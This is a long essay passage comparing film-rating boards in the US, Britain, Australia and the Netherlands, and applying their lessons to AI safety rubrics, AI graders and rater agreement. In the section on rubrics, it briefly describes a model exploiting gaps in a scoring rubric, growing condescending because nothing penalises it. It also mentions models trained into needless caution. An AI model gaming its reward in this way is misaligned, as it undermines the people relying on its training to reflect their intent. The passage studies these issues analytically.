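Suppose nine raters watch a film with three f-words, and five of them believe most parents would accept it at PG-13. Five votes would be enough under a simple majority, but the board requires six, so the film gets an R even though most raters think most parents would disagree. The board tolerates some such mistakes to keep the rule predictable. With a simple majority, every distributor whose film had a second f-word would have a good reason to argue about context, and the rule would soon become another standard.

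The Motion Picture Association's *Common Descriptor Elements*, an online guide for parents, says that a PG-13 film may contain one f-word and, "although not the norm, possibly one or two more". It gives no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how often the board makes these exceptions. Deseret News reported in November 2025 that the guide revealed more about the board's criteria than ever before, but the guide does not replace the formal rules for film-makers.

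The current wording would have allowed the raters to consider a PG-13 for the uncut version of *The King's Speech*. Joan Graves had feared that an exception for one film would look arbitrary. A set procedure partly answers that objection, because it fixes the acceptable reasons and the size of the majority before anyone knows which film will need them. The British equivalent is looser. The BBFC says there will occasionally be "strong arguments" for a lower rating than its policy would suggest, and gives *Saving Private Ryan* as an example. This lets the board respond to an unusual film, but distributors can't tell how strong the arguments have to be.

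More detail does not always make a system easier to follow. The American guide distinguishes "strong bloody violence" from "strong/bloody violence". The slash means that much of the violence is strong or bloody but not both, so the second label is generally less severe. An examiner who uses these phrases every week can learn the difference, but a parent who sees one on a poster is unlikely to suspect that the punctuation means anything.

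### Guidelines for raters and AI graders

An AI developer must choose between a rule and a standard for each guideline it writes. "Answers to medical questions must recommend seeing a doctor" is a rule. Raters will find it easy to apply, but training on their judgements may teach the model to recommend a doctor for a paper cut. "Answers to medical questions should be suitably cautious" is a standard. It avoids this problem, but each rater will have to decide what is suitable.

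A developer could keep the rule and allow exceptions by a two-thirds vote, as the American board does, but this requires several people to judge the same item. A project with one rater per comparison would have to send possible exceptions to a panel. Letting the single rater waive the rule would bring back the personal judgement the rule was meant to keep out.

AI graders can also hide vague wording. When human examiners keep disagreeing about whether a scene is "moderate", their disagreement suggests to the board that the word is unclear. A single AI grader may apply its own reading consistently, and the developer could mistake that consistency for a clear guideline. One precaution is to give the same guidelines to graders built on different models, and to some people, and then read the cases on which they disagree before rewriting anything. Some disagreements will come from unclear or conflicting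 guidelines, and others from mistakes. Agreement would not prove that the wording is clear, either. All eight members of the Dallas board who voted on *Viva Maria* voted the same way, and models that learned from similar text may share a misreading.

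## Breaking one judgement into smaller questions

An Australian examiner has to decide whether a film's impact is moderate or strong, and no definition settles the question. As Mulder and colleagues explain, NICAM instead asks Dutch coders questions about what the film contains, without asking them to choose an age. A fixed key then turns their answers into a rating.

The academics Patti Valkenburg, Johannes Beentjes, Peter Nikken and Ed Tan designed the system and described its first version in *Kijkwijzer* (2002). The method works because people can often agree on the details of a film even when they disagree about the film as a whole. For example, two parents who disagree about whether a film could harm a ten-year-old may still agree that a man in it gets his arm cut off.

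### From answers to an age

According to Kijkwijzer's *How is a classification made?*, a coder watches the production closely and answers sixty questions online about violence, fear, sex, discrimination, drugs and alcohol, and coarse language. A computer program then calculates an age rating for each issue, and the highest becomes the overall rating. A film that scores 6 for violence, 12 for fear and "all ages" for everything else is rated 12.

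Coarse language is an exception and gets a symbol but no age rating. *Uitleg over de verschillende pictogrammen*, Kijkwijzer's factsheet on the symbols, explains that this is because it is unclear which age group is most sensitive to such language. Two-year-olds already repeat phrases they hear in the media, and older children and teenagers pick up swearing too. So the f-words in *The King's Speech*, which got the film an R rating in America, could not raise its age rating under this key.

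For violence in fiction, the key in version 1.1 of the questionnaire depended on whether the violence was feasible, was "impressive", caused serious injuries, and was slapstick. The examples below come from version 1.2, the coding form of NICAM (2004), in which "intrusive" seems to have replaced "impressive".

| Question | Examples that count | Examples that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Could people actually do this? | Karate in *The Karate Kid*, pistol fights, an attack with a tank | Laser fights in *Star Wars*, Superman blowing people away |
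| Does the violence seem to be in earnest? | Boxing in *Rocky*, the shooting in *Nikita* | Sword fights in *Hook*, space combat in *Star Trek* |
| Are there serious injuries? | Gushing blood, cut throats, severed limbs | A small bullet hole with a little blood, a broken nose, a black eye |
| Is all the violence slapstick? | Laurel and Hardy, *The Naked Gun* | *Pulp Fiction* |

In *Home Alone* (1990), an eight-year-old defends his house against two burglars with a series of traps, including swinging paint tins and a blowtorch. The violence is feasible, because people could do these things, and it is impressive in the designers' sense, because the burglars are plainly hurt. Those two answers would give the film a 12, but all the violence is slapstick, which lowers the rating to 6. NICAM names the film as an example of slapstick, so coders don't have to decide whether it qualifies.

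Because of the word "all", the film would have lost its reduction and gone back up to 12 if the director had added one serious beating, even with the other hundred minutes unchanged.

*Pulp Fiction* (1994) is a crime film with a lot of comedy. The gangsters use ordinary guns, so the violence is feasible, and a coder would almost certainly find it impressive. NICAM lists the film as an example of serious injuries and as its one example of violence that isn't slapstick. The first two answers already put it at 12, and the injuries point to a higher rating, which at the time could only be 16. The film plays one of its bloodiest deaths, an accidental shot in a moving car, largely for laughs, but this doesn't change the result because the rest of the violence is not slapstick. The coder still has to answer questions about rape, drugs and swearing, but those answers can't lower the rating, because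 it is set by the highest age that any answer produces.

### What the designers learned

The designers found that coders needed explicit examples to answer reliably. Without examples, "serious injury" would be about as vague as the Australian "strong impact". Once NICAM has put a broken nose on one side of the line and a cut throat on the other, coders only have to judge the injuries in between. The examples become less useful as they age, because a coder who has never seen *Nikita* learns nothing from its place on the list.

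They also found that coders missed some violence when they had only one chance to report it, and that overlapping questions caught it. In the 2004 form, coders answer separate questions about hand-to-hand fighting, weapons, war, torture and violence against criminals. The example for the last is *Air Force One*, in which the American president fights the hijackers of his plane. Someone who thinks of violence as something villains do might overlook the president's punches, but would find it hard to answer no to a question about good people attacking bad ones. Coders also answer questions about serious injuries under both violence and fear.

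Overlapping questions make overrating more likely when a single yes can raise the rating. Suppose that each of ten questions could lift a harmless film to a 12, and that a coder wrongly answers yes to each of them 2% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, so the coder would overrate nearly one harmless film in five. Real mistakes are probably not independent. NICAM may have had this problem in mind when it shortened the form. By version 4.1, it had merged the five kinds of violence into one question with five sets of examples.

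The designers dropped psychological violence because coders could not identify it reliably. That is sensible if the aim is consistent ratings, but psychological violence can still be harmful. If a husband in a film spends two hours terrorising his wife without touching her, coders will not record it under the violence questions. They may record it under the fear questions, but on the 2004 form they look for people who are "extremely frightened", with signs such as sweating, shaking or screaming. They could easily miss the fear of a wife who has learned to keep still and say nothing.

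Parts of the discarded category survived or came back as things coders could see on screen. The 2004 form covers mockery of talk-show guests, with *Jerry Springer* as the example. Version 4.1 covers visible threats with a gun or knife, and one of its examples is the scene in *Reservoir Dogs* just before a gangster cuts off a policeman's ear. The designers also left out whether violence in a film is punished, and neither form has a question about this for fiction. But the factsheet, which is recent enough to include the newest age categories, lists punishment as one of the three features that determine the violence rating, so NICAM presumably found a way to ask about it later.

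The fourth lesson was to abandon genre as a criterion. A coder would struggle to say whether *Pulp Fiction* is a comedy, and a distributor would have an obvious reason to call it one. The 2004 form kept one large exception. For a slapstick cartoon like *Tom and Jerry*, the coder ticked a box and skipped the whole questionnaire, however violent the cartoon was.

### Later versions

NICAM has revised the questions many times. NICAM's *Expansion of the Kijkwijzer classification system* (2007) announced the fourth version, which extended discrimination to cover demeaning portrayals of women. That version also gave music videos their own questions, because the ones for films had not suited them. Under version 4.1, coders check music videos, but not feature films, for close-ups of the crotch or buttocks.

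Version 4.1 also has an early question that fits poorly with the rest of the method because it requires a judgement of the whole work. After saying whether the production is a music video, coders say whether it is entirely harmless, and they may answer yes only if they are absolutely sure. This saves time on programmes like *Teletubbies*, but NICAM explains "entirely harmless" as suitable for all ages, and Kijkwijzer claims to leave suitability to parents. The guidance on swearing also requires judgement, since coders must consider the context, and one rude word in a children's programme can be enough.

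In 2018, NICAM's scientific committee prompted changes to account for injured animals and for how series for teenagers depict suicide, according to Mulder and colleagues. The ages 14 and 18 followed in January 2020 to make the ratings finer-grained, according to Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister voor Basis- en Voortgezet Onderwijs en Media* (2020), a minister's letter to the Dutch parliament. The factsheet's reason for adding 14 is that children of about that age get better at reminding themselves that a frightening scene isn't real. NICAM also added a symbol for dangerous stunts and challenges in 2020. The system began with four ages, and Better Internet for Kids' *Viewing guide Dutch audiovisual classification system* lists seven, along with seven symbols.

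Each of these changes applied to every new film at once. If the BBFC wanted its examiners to take suicide more seriously, it would have to rewrite its guidelines and hope the examiners all read the new wording the same way. NICAM can change a question or an age in the key and know what rating any set of answers will produce.

### What the questions leave out

That control comes from moving the dispute from the coders to whoever writes the key, which doesn't settle it. Somebody had to decide that slapstick makes violence less harmful, and that this justifies lowering the rating from 12 to 6 in a case like *Home Alone*. A coder who thinks small children are *more* likely to copy a funny assault can't act on that view. This helps consistency, and critics know exactly which line of the key to attack. But if the key is wrong about slapstick, every slapstick film gets the wrong rating, whereas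 a panel of examiners with different opinions would have got some of them right.

NICAM's spot checks found that between 86% and 92% of television classifications were correct from 2015 to 2018, but "correct" meant that they matched NICAM's own classification under the same system. A mistake in the key could therefore affect both classifications without lowering the accuracy figure.

The key leaves out some things that most viewers would consider important, such as quantity. Nearly every question in the 2004 form offers a choice only between "never" and once or more, so a film with one severed hand gets the same answer as a film with forty. (The main exception is sexual acts, which have a separate answer for "often".) The key also doesn't account for accumulation across issues. A film that scores 12 for violence, fear and sex gets the same 12 as a film that reaches 12 on one issue and is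 otherwise harmless. Australian examiners, by contrast, have to consider the cumulative effect.

Nor do the Dutch coders judge a film's purpose, so admiring its seriousness would not change their answers. The BBFC uses *Saving Private Ryan*, Steven Spielberg's film about the Normandy landings, as its example of a film that may merit leniency, while NICAM's 2004 form lists it as an example of serious injuries, mutilated bodies and extremely frightened people.

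The questions on discrimination make only a narrow allowance for a film's message. NICAM gives *Schindler's List*, about a man who rescues Jews from the Holocaust, as an example of a production that contains discrimination. A film can offset this by explicitly rejecting discrimination, which means that it is "clearly stated during the production" that discrimination is wrong. NICAM's example is *12 Angry Men*, in which the jurors argue about prejudice out loud. A film that makes the same point through what happens to its characters seems to be at a disadvantage.

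A BBFC examiner can take all of this into account, but another examiner may weigh it differently, and a distributor can't check the weighing. The Dutch method suits a system with hundreds of coders who work for competing companies, because they would be tempted to use any discretion to justify a lower rating. The British method suits a small staff who can discuss a difficult film with each other.

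Smaller questions hardly work at all for some material. In 2022 and 2023, NICAM studied whether the questionnaire could be used on social media. The experts interviewed for *Onderzoek toepassing Kijkwijzer voor social mediaplatforms Instagram en TikTok* (2023) saw very little scope for it, partly because answering the questions would take disproportionately long compared with the length of the videos. NICAM also concluded that some of the harm did not come from any single video. One clip about dieting may not harm a girl who watches it, but the platform's algorithm then offers her more and more of them, and a coder who rates each clip separately will never see the sequence.

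### Rubrics for AI

AI developers use much the same method when they score a model's answers with a rubric, a list of small criteria with points attached. A rater or an AI grader decides which criteria an answer meets. The score, usually the points earned divided by the maximum possible, becomes the reward in training.

Suppose a user asks whether to stop taking antidepressants. The rubric gives 5 points for telling the user to speak to the prescriber first, 3 for explaining withdrawal symptoms and 2 for asking why the user wants to stop, and it takes away 4 for lecturing. Answer A does all four and scores 6. Answer B does only the first two and scores 8, so training will favour B. If the penalty for lecturing were 1 point, A would score 9 and training would favour A. The raters could agree on every criterion in both cases, but whoever chose the penalty settled the contested question of how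 bad it is to lecture someone who may be in danger.

OpenAI used an early version of this for safety. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) broke the company's refusal policy into simple propositions, such as whether an answer contains an apology or judges the user. An AI grader estimated whether each proposition was true, and the researchers added a weighted sum of the estimates to the score from an ordinary reward model. On a measure that combines avoiding unsafe answers with avoiding needless refusals, their model scored 97.1, against 91.7 for a model trained on human feedback. This is good evidence that small questions can make a model follow a policy, but the study didn't test the policy itself, which OpenAI had fixed beforehand. The company also acknowledged that the method is harder to apply to subjective tasks such as judging an essay.

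One advantage of rubrics over a film questionnaire is that a developer can write new questions for every request, while NICAM needs the same ones for thousands of films. For *HealthBench* (2025), a test of medical conversations, Arora, Wei and colleagues had 262 physicians write 48,562 criteria, each worth between −10 and 10 points, for 5,000 conversations. A physician writing criteria for one frightened patient can allow for that patient's circumstances, which restores much of the context that Kijkwijzer loses. But the physician is then making the judgement in context, as a BBFC examiner does, except before seeing the answer, and two physicians might well write different rubrics for the same patient.

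Rubrics may make people agree more without making their verdicts better. In *TICKing All the Boxes*, Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2024) gave human judges a checklist for each request before they scored a model's answer. Agreement, corrected for chance, rose from 0.194 to 0.256. That is still low, and the requests were everyday ones rather than a selection of moral disputes. The dress-code and school-meal experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues gives reason for caution about validity, because verdicts built up from answers to smaller questions were stricter than direct ones.

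A missing criterion probably does more damage in AI training than in film classification. Kijkwijzer's violence questions don't cover a husband who terrorises his wife without touching her, but few directors will rewrite a script to exploit that. Training, however, reinforces whatever raises the score. Suppose a rubric penalises insults but not condescension, because raters couldn't agree on what was condescending. A model can then become more condescending without losing points, and it will if condescension helps it meet the other criteria.

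When a rubric adds up points, good qualities can offset bad ones. An answer that earns 10 points for warmth, clarity and detail but loses 8 for recommending a dangerous dose scores 2, which puts it ahead of a curt but safe answer that scores 1. Kijkwijzer's rule prevents this because the worst issue sets the age, and no other issue can lower it. A developer can get the same effect by automatically failing any answer that recommends a dangerous dose and adding up points only for the rest.

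## Choosing judges, training them and measuring their agreement

A board has to find people who can fill in a questionnaire or apply broader guidelines, like the British and Australian ones. It then has to check whether a colleague would have given the film the same rating.

### Four kinds of examiner

The BBFC's *Student FAQs* state that its compliance officers need a broad knowledge of film and experience in a field such as media regulation, law or child development, but no particular qualification. According to an older edition, the board received films in 52 languages. Every team that classified a Bollywood film included someone with a thorough understanding of South Asian culture, partly to judge how the intended audience would react to it.

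Specialists are more likely to recognise a drug or an obscure insult, and they remember how the board classified the last similar film. But people who watch films for a living may stop reacting to them as the public does.

The US board, CARA, hires parents for that reason. It describes its examiners as "not industry experts" but members of the audience the ratings are meant for. Under the Motion Picture Association's rules, the chair tries to pick a group that reflects the diversity of American parents, and keeps most of their names secret so that film-makers and the public cannot pressure them. Examiners must leave once all their children have turned 21. These rules protect the board against losing touch with families and against pressure from the studios, whose fees pay for it.

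They do so imperfectly, since an examiner who joins with a fifteen-year-old may still be rating films for small children when that child is twenty. Parents who have rated films for several years are also no longer typical parents, and training makes them even less typical. But a board that replaced everyone at once would lose its knowledge of how it had handled earlier cases, so it promotes a few experienced examiners to lead the discussions. Deseret News reports that there are three. The seven-year limit doesn't seem to apply to them, since the Motion Picture Association lists a senior rater, Mario Moogan, who joined in 2012.

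Australia tries to appoint a Classification Board that resembles the country's population. In 2024–25 its members included a fine-art valuer, a former cinema manager and a retired woman who had trained customs officers to read X-ray images. Its temporary members included a university student and a medical defence lawyer. Each term lasts up to five years, and members can serve no more than seven years in total. The mix of backgrounds protects against one profession or generation setting the standard for everyone, while the limit on service keeps long-serving members from replacing that standard with their own.

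However, the board is too small to be statistically representative of Australia. It had five permanent members at the end of that year. If one in five Australians held some view about swearing, there would be a 33% chance that none of five randomly chosen members held it. Temporary members used to add more variety, but they worked only 91 days in 2024–25, down from 905 three years earlier.

The Dutch system uses the companies' own employees as coders. *Info Kijkwijzer 2014* (2014) explains that a coder attends a training course, passes an exam, and receives a handbook and a personal login for classifying productions on the employer's behalf. This protects against delay and expense, because a company that releases more films can train more coders. It also creates a conflict of interest, which NICAM tries to limit with the fixed questionnaire, regular checks and a complaints procedure.

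Dutch coders also get little practice. Mulder and colleagues report about 300 coders and 8,092 classifications in 2018, an average of 27 each, or roughly one a fortnight. A British compliance officer watches five or six hours of material every working day. A coder who last answered the question about serious injuries a month ago will probably need the handbook, while a compliance officer may have assessed several serious injuries that week.

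### Pairs, panels and referral

Two BBFC officers watch each cinema film together, but an officer usually watches discs and streaming content alone. The board allocates the work at random, so a distributor can't choose a lenient officer. Officers tag issues on an online platform as they watch. They then write a short report and recommend a rating to an approval team. Compliance managers refer especially difficult cases to more senior staff called Statutory Classifiers, who make the final decision.

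In a diary in *What we do*, the BBFC's guide for children, an officer describes watching a horror film alone and finding it a bit scary but not too bloody, and sometimes funny. The officer recommended a 12 and sent the analysis to a manager for approval. A manager who reads such a report can spot a weak argument, but probably not a scene the officer missed. For borderline cases, other people sometimes watch the whole work again.

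Two examiners catch more mistakes than one. Suppose each film belongs in one of two categories, and an examiner working alone picks the wrong one 20% of the time, possibly without anyone noticing. If two such examiners make their mistakes independently, they will both be wrong about only 4% of films. They will disagree about another 32%, and the board can have someone else review those, though this means extra work on about a third of the films. Pairs also help less if both examiners learned the same misreading in training, because they will then make the same mistakes.

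Under the procedure in the older FAQs, if a pair disagreed about a film, another team of two or three watched it. The staff might then discuss the key scenes at their weekly meeting or send them to the chief executive and the presidents. The board often had a second team watch very contentious films even if the first pair had agreed. The BBFC's *How films get classified* says the board uses several teams to get a range of opinion, but aims for consensus in the end.

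Examiners on the US board vote on a film's rating both before and after they discuss it. Each fills in a preliminary ballot after the screening. A senior rater then leads the discussion, and everyone fills in a final ballot with a rating and the content that justifies it. Voting before the discussion matters because a confident colleague can easily persuade the others, and after that nobody can tell how many would have chosen an R by themselves. By comparing the two sets of ballots, the board could measure how often its examiners agree and how often discussion changes their minds. Outsiders can't make this comparison because the rules keep the ballots confidential.

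Australian members take handwritten notes on blue paper, known as "Blues", and use them to discuss the moments with the most impact. The director chooses which members take part in each decision.

Some of what examiners watch is distressing. The British board's older FAQs single out footage of real death and injury, and say that every officer finds different things hard to watch. Australian board members can call an assistance service at any time, and have individual sessions with a psychologist every quarter and a group session once a year, as required by the material they have been classifying.

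A board has a professional reason to provide this support as well as a humane one, because an examiner who has grown numb to violence, or has come to dread it, will probably rate it differently. The American rules address part of this problem by allowing the chair to space out screenings when a distributor submits several versions of a film, so that the examiners don't become less sensitive to the content.

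### Testing the Dutch coders

NICAM publishes more about its examiners' performance than the other three systems seem to. Every year, all its coders classify the same film or television episode. NICAM compares their answers with its own reference classification. Coders who skip the test may no longer classify anything, and coders who do badly have to resit it. Mulder and colleagues report the results alongside those of the spot checks on real productions:

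| | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coders who matched the reference in the yearly test | 74% | 63% | 85% | 77% |
| Correct cinema ratings | 100% | 100% | 87% | 93% |
| Correct television ratings | 90% | 92% | 90% | 86% |
| Correct video-on-demand ratings | 67% | 87% | 71% | 89% |

In a typical year, about a quarter of the coders failed to match the reference, although all had passed an exam to get the job. The exam may not be very demanding, since all 53 people who took the training in 2016 passed, as did all 127 in 2018.

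The changes from year to year are harder to interpret because each test uses a single title. If the 2016 title contained an ambiguous injury and the 2017 title did not, the score could rise from 63% to 85% without any coder improving. A test with ten short clips would much better separate the coders' skill from the difficulty of the material, though it would not show whether coders can stay attentive for a whole film.

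Accuracy on real productions was mostly higher than in the test, probably because much of what coders classify is easy, such as cookery programmes that are clearly harmless. The Dutch regulator noted that the cinema and television figures had fallen, but Mulder and colleagues still judged accuracy to be high.

The evaluation doesn't give sample sizes, so neither reading is secure. The figures for video on demand look as if they came from small samples. If NICAM had checked 15 titles a year, for instance, the rise from 67% to 87% would mean three more correct ratings.

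In 2019 NICAM and the regulator agreed on a more systematic check, using a random sample of 180 titles from cinema, television and video on demand every two years. They wanted it to detect a change of more than six percentage points from the running two-year average, at what they called a significance level of .85.

A sample of 180 gives a rough overall figure. If the coders' true accuracy is 90%, about 95% of such samples will put it between 86% and 94%. But if accuracy fell by six points, the sample would show a fall of more than six only about half the time, because chance is as likely to make the drop look smaller as larger. Estimates for each medium are much less precise. With 60 titles from each, the range for cinema alone would be roughly 82% to 98%, so NICAM could easily miss a serious decline there.

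### Agreement beyond chance

A board can also compare examiners with each other, which doesn't require a reference classification. The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which they agree, but this can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the other.

Suppose two judges watch 100 clips and decide whether to restrict each one to adults:

| | B restricts | B allows | Total |
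|---|---|---|---|
| **A restricts** | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| **A allows** | 5 | 80 | 85 |
| **Total** | 15 | 85 | 100 |

They agree on 90 clips. But each judge allows 85% of the clips, so they would often agree even if neither had watched any. If both answered at random in those proportions, they would both restrict 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25% of clips and both allow 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25%, so they would agree on 74.5% by chance.

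Cohen's kappa, a close relative of the Fleiss' kappa in the hate-speech experiment, measures how much of the remaining distance the judges covered:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.61

By a common convention, "substantial" agreement begins at 0.61. Yet of the 20 clips that at least one judge wanted to restrict, the judges agreed on only 10, so the result for a clip at risk of restriction depends heavily on who watches it.

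The same 90% agreement can give very different kappas. If the judges had both restricted 45 clips and both allowed 45, kappa would be 0.80. If they had both allowed 90 and never agreed on a restriction, it would be slightly below zero. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) compared three AI graders marking answers about medical treatment. On one criterion, the graders had high raw agreement but low kappas because nearly all the answers fell into the same category.

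Kappa also depends on the mix of material. A board that tests its examiners on cartoons will get a different figure from one that tests them on war films, even if the examiners are equally good.

Ordinary kappa also does not account for the order of categories such as age ratings, so it counts a disagreement between 12 and 14 the same as one between 6 and 18. Weighted kappa can give less weight to smaller disagreements.

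In a hypothetical example, two pairs of examiners rate 100 films as all ages, 12 or 16, and each pair agrees on 80 of them. Anna and Ben's 20 disagreements are all between neighbouring categories. Whenever Carla and Dirk disagree, one says all ages and the other says 16. If every examiner puts 40 films in all ages, 20 in 12 and 40 in 16, both pairs have a kappa of 0.69. If disagreements between neighbouring categories get half credit, Anna and Ben's kappa rises to 0.79 and Carla and Dirk's falls to 0.58.

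In *IndicSafe* (2026), a test of AI safety in South Asian languages, weighting raised the average kappa between an AI grader and human annotators from 0.64 to 0.67. For prompts about misinformation and conspiracy theories, it rose from 0.59 to 0.71, so many of those disagreements must have been small.

Giving partial credit for near misses requires a judgement about which disagreements matter more. Moving a film from PG to 12A in Britain hardly changes who can see it, since younger children can still go with an adult, but moving it from 12A to 15 shuts them out. A board that gave both steps the same weight would understate the more serious disagreement.

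No version of kappa can show that the judges are right. Two examiners who don't know Hindi slang may both miss an obscene insult and agree that a film deserves a U rating. Adding an examiner who knows the slang would lower the team's agreement but make the rating more accurate.

### How far raters of AI agree

The higher recent agreement figures in AI safety come from raters who apply a stated rule. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), pairs of people judged whether 90 model responses broke specified rules. They agreed with each other on 88.9% of the responses (kappa 0.76), and an AI grader agreed with the individual raters 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71). *Chain of Risk* (2026) had two AI graders and three people score the severity of 80 examples from 1 to 5. After the researchers converted the scores to safe or unsafe, the kappa between graders and people was 0.71 for the models' reasoning and 0.74 for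 their final answers. On every measure in that study, the graders agreed with the people at least as well as the people agreed with each other.

*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports a lower figure. One person practised on 30 responses, then sorted 105 others by how the model had behaved. This rater chose the same label as an automated pipeline for 72 of them (68.6%, with a kappa of 0.56). As the paper acknowledges, a check with one person can't show how far people would agree with each other. With only 105 responses, even the figure for this rater's agreement with the pipeline has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way.

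These figures are all averages, which can hide poor agreement on contested cases. A grader that agrees with people on 98% of 80 easy items and 55% of 20 hard ones scores 89% overall. In *IndicSafe*, the kappa between the grader and the annotators was 0.71 for harmful instructions and 0.56 for tricky or ambiguous prompts. In *The Biased Oracle* (2025), four members of the research team scored the empathy of AI-written medical explanations. The more their scores varied, the further two AI graders' scores tended to be from the team's average. A good score on easy items is therefore a poor guide to how a grader will handle disputed ones. The *Biased Oracle* result doesn't prove that the graders misjudged the disputed cases, because the average is a weaker target when people disagree.

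*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) therefore sorts items by how far people agree about them before it tests an AI grader. It also corrects an unfair comparison. Researchers often measure how well a grader matches the pooled answer of several people, then compare that with how well individual people match each other. Pooling cancels out some individual quirks, so the pooled answer is easier to match. A fairer test holds back one person, pools the others, and compares how well the grader and that person each match the pool. In a test on summaries of computer code, GPT-4-turbo did significantly worse than people by this standard, even on items where people largely agreed. Code summaries raise few moral disputes, but the same method would suit safety ratings.

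### Whether disagreement follows background

A developer can average out random disagreement among raters by hiring more of them, but if the disagreement follows age or ethnicity, the average depends on which raters the developer hires.

To study this, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 Americans each rate all 350 conversations in a set on 16 safety criteria. In these conversations, people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. A typical project gets three to five ratings per conversation. They aimed for equal numbers of raters in 12 groups that combined three age bands with four racial or ethnic groups. They also collected 60 to 70 ratings for each of 990 conversations from raters in the United States and India.

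Which group agreed most depended on the measure. Latino raters had the highest agreement by a standard reliability statistic, while White raters had the highest when the researchers counted how many people in a group had picked the group's most popular answer. As with the two judges and their 100 clips, a group scores higher on the second kind of measure if its members mostly give the same answer to everything.

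The numbers are also small for comparisons between groups. After removing 19 raters for poor work, Aroyo and colleagues had 104 left, including 25 white and 13 multiracial raters, and nearly half of them were in the youngest age band. Some of the 19 had worked suspiciously fast, which is a good reason to drop them. Dropping the others is harder to justify. They had given every conversation the same label, which could be laziness, but a person who sincerely believes that a chatbot's words can't hurt anyone would do the same.

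Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, tried to work out what individual raters object to without asking them, because people often can't explain their own decisions accurately and written explanations take time. They listed 483 concepts that might bear on safety, such as ammunition, and used software to mark which ones were present in each text, about ten on average. They then fitted a simple model to each rater's past labels. The model treats a text as safe unless it contains something that the rater tends to mark as unsafe, and it gives each concept a weight. If drugs have a high weight in one rater's model and almost none in another's, the researchers can see that the two raters differ on drugs.

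The models predicted the labels of AI raters with more than 80% accuracy. When the researchers applied the method to the DICES ratings, they found systematic differences in what demographic groups considered unsafe. This is better evidence than a difference in overall strictness, because two groups can mark the same number of conversations as unsafe for different reasons. But the finding describes groups, so it doesn't justify a developer hiring one young Latina and treating her answers as the opinion of young Latinas.

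Oesterling and colleagues also match remedies to the causes of disagreement. Better training helps if a rater has misunderstood the task, for example by labelling the user's question instead of the model's answer. Rewriting the policy helps if it is unclear. But raters who understand a policy perfectly may still disagree because they hold different values, and neither remedy will resolve that disagreement by itself.

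An unclear policy and a difference in values are hard to separate in practice. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of a policy that a model should encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Clarifying this would mean favouring one person's idea of freedom over another's.

### Keeping the spread or taking the majority

Developers usually reduce several ratings to one label by majority vote. Aroyo and colleagues argue for keeping the whole spread of answers, with some information about who gave them. Oesterling and colleagues object that majority voting handles disagreement the same way whether it comes from carelessness, unclear policy or differences in values, and can silence minorities.

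Suppose that all 13 multiracial raters in DICES considered an answer unsafe and the other 91 raters considered it safe. The majority label would be "safe", and the 12.5% who disagreed would look like ordinary noise unless the developer compared the ratings by racial group. If the developer had used only three of these raters, chosen at random, there would be a 67% chance of including none of the 13 and recording a unanimous verdict of "safe".

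A majority label doesn't record how large the majority was. An answer that 95% of raters call unsafe gets the same label as one that 55% call unsafe, although a developer might reasonably treat the first as a clear mistake and send the second to a panel.

Even when judges disagree, the product has to act one way or the other. A chatbot can't answer a request 55% and refuse it 45%. It could refuse some users at random, but that would satisfy nobody. Film boards have the same problem, because a cinema has to know whether to let a twelve-year-old in. Collecting the spread of judgements also doesn't guarantee that training will preserve it, since ordinary reward training can turn a 60–40 preference into near-certainty.

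This is a good reason to make a single decision, but not to discard the ratings behind it. A developer that keeps the spread of ratings can choose a different threshold for each kind of risk. It might refuse a request if 10% of raters see a serious danger in answering, but allow a swear word unless half of them object. If it later decides that 10% was too cautious, it can raise the threshold without hiring more raters. With majority labels it can't do either, because an answer that 10% of raters flagged looks the same as one that nobody flagged. Someone still has to choose the thresholds, and people will disagree about those too, but they can see what they are disagreeing about.

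The US board does something similar for parents. It publishes a single rating with a short description, such as "language", which the senior staff and examiners write from the reasons given on the ballots. A mother who doesn't mind swearing can see that *The King's Speech* is rated R only for language and take her son to it.

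## Hearing appeals and correcting mistakes

Some wrong ratings get past trained examiners and second opinions. They stay in force until somebody objects and persuades the board, or a body above it, to change them. The four systems differ in who can object and how wrong a rating has to be before it changes.

### Four ways to challenge a rating

A distributor unhappy with a British rating can ask the BBFC to reconsider it. According to the BBFC's *Cuts, Rejects and Appeals*, reconsideration is free and normally takes less than ten working days. With a cinema film, the distributor can also go to the local council, and so can any member of the public. Hull's council, for example, gave one film a 12A for a short run, then told its makers that the BBFC's 15 would apply to further screenings. Screen Daily reported that the council restored the 12A after a hearing, in time for three screenings at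 one cinema.

The distributor of a disc can appeal to the Video Appeals Committee, which exists because the Video Recordings Act requires a route of appeal. The BBFC's *Terms and conditions* treat a rating as accepted if the distributor does not respond within 42 days of the offer. The distributor of a title released only online can ask for reconsideration but cannot appeal to the committee.

The committee hears very few cases. The Reprobate's *Censorship's Lack Of Appeal* (2022), an article hostile to the BBFC, counted 18 appeals since 1985 and none since 2007. In the first, a distributor overturned an R18 rating that the board had imposed because it regarded mud wrestling as sexual violence. The BBFC thinks the lack of recent cases shows how well reconsideration works. The Reprobate blames the cost. An appeal used to cost £5,000 plus tax, on top of any lawyers' fees, but the BBFC has since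 halved the charge. The winner gets the charge back, but the British distributors of *Human Centipede 2* still dropped a planned appeal because they could not afford the risk. Both explanations could be partly true, and the number of appeals alone cannot show which matters more.

The American appeals board is harder to persuade. According to CARA (2024), a rating changes only if two-thirds of the board find it "clearly erroneous". A member who would have chosen PG-13 should still vote to keep an R if they find it defensible. The board's members come from film distribution and exhibition, whereas the raters whose decisions they review are parents CARA chose for having no ties to the industry.

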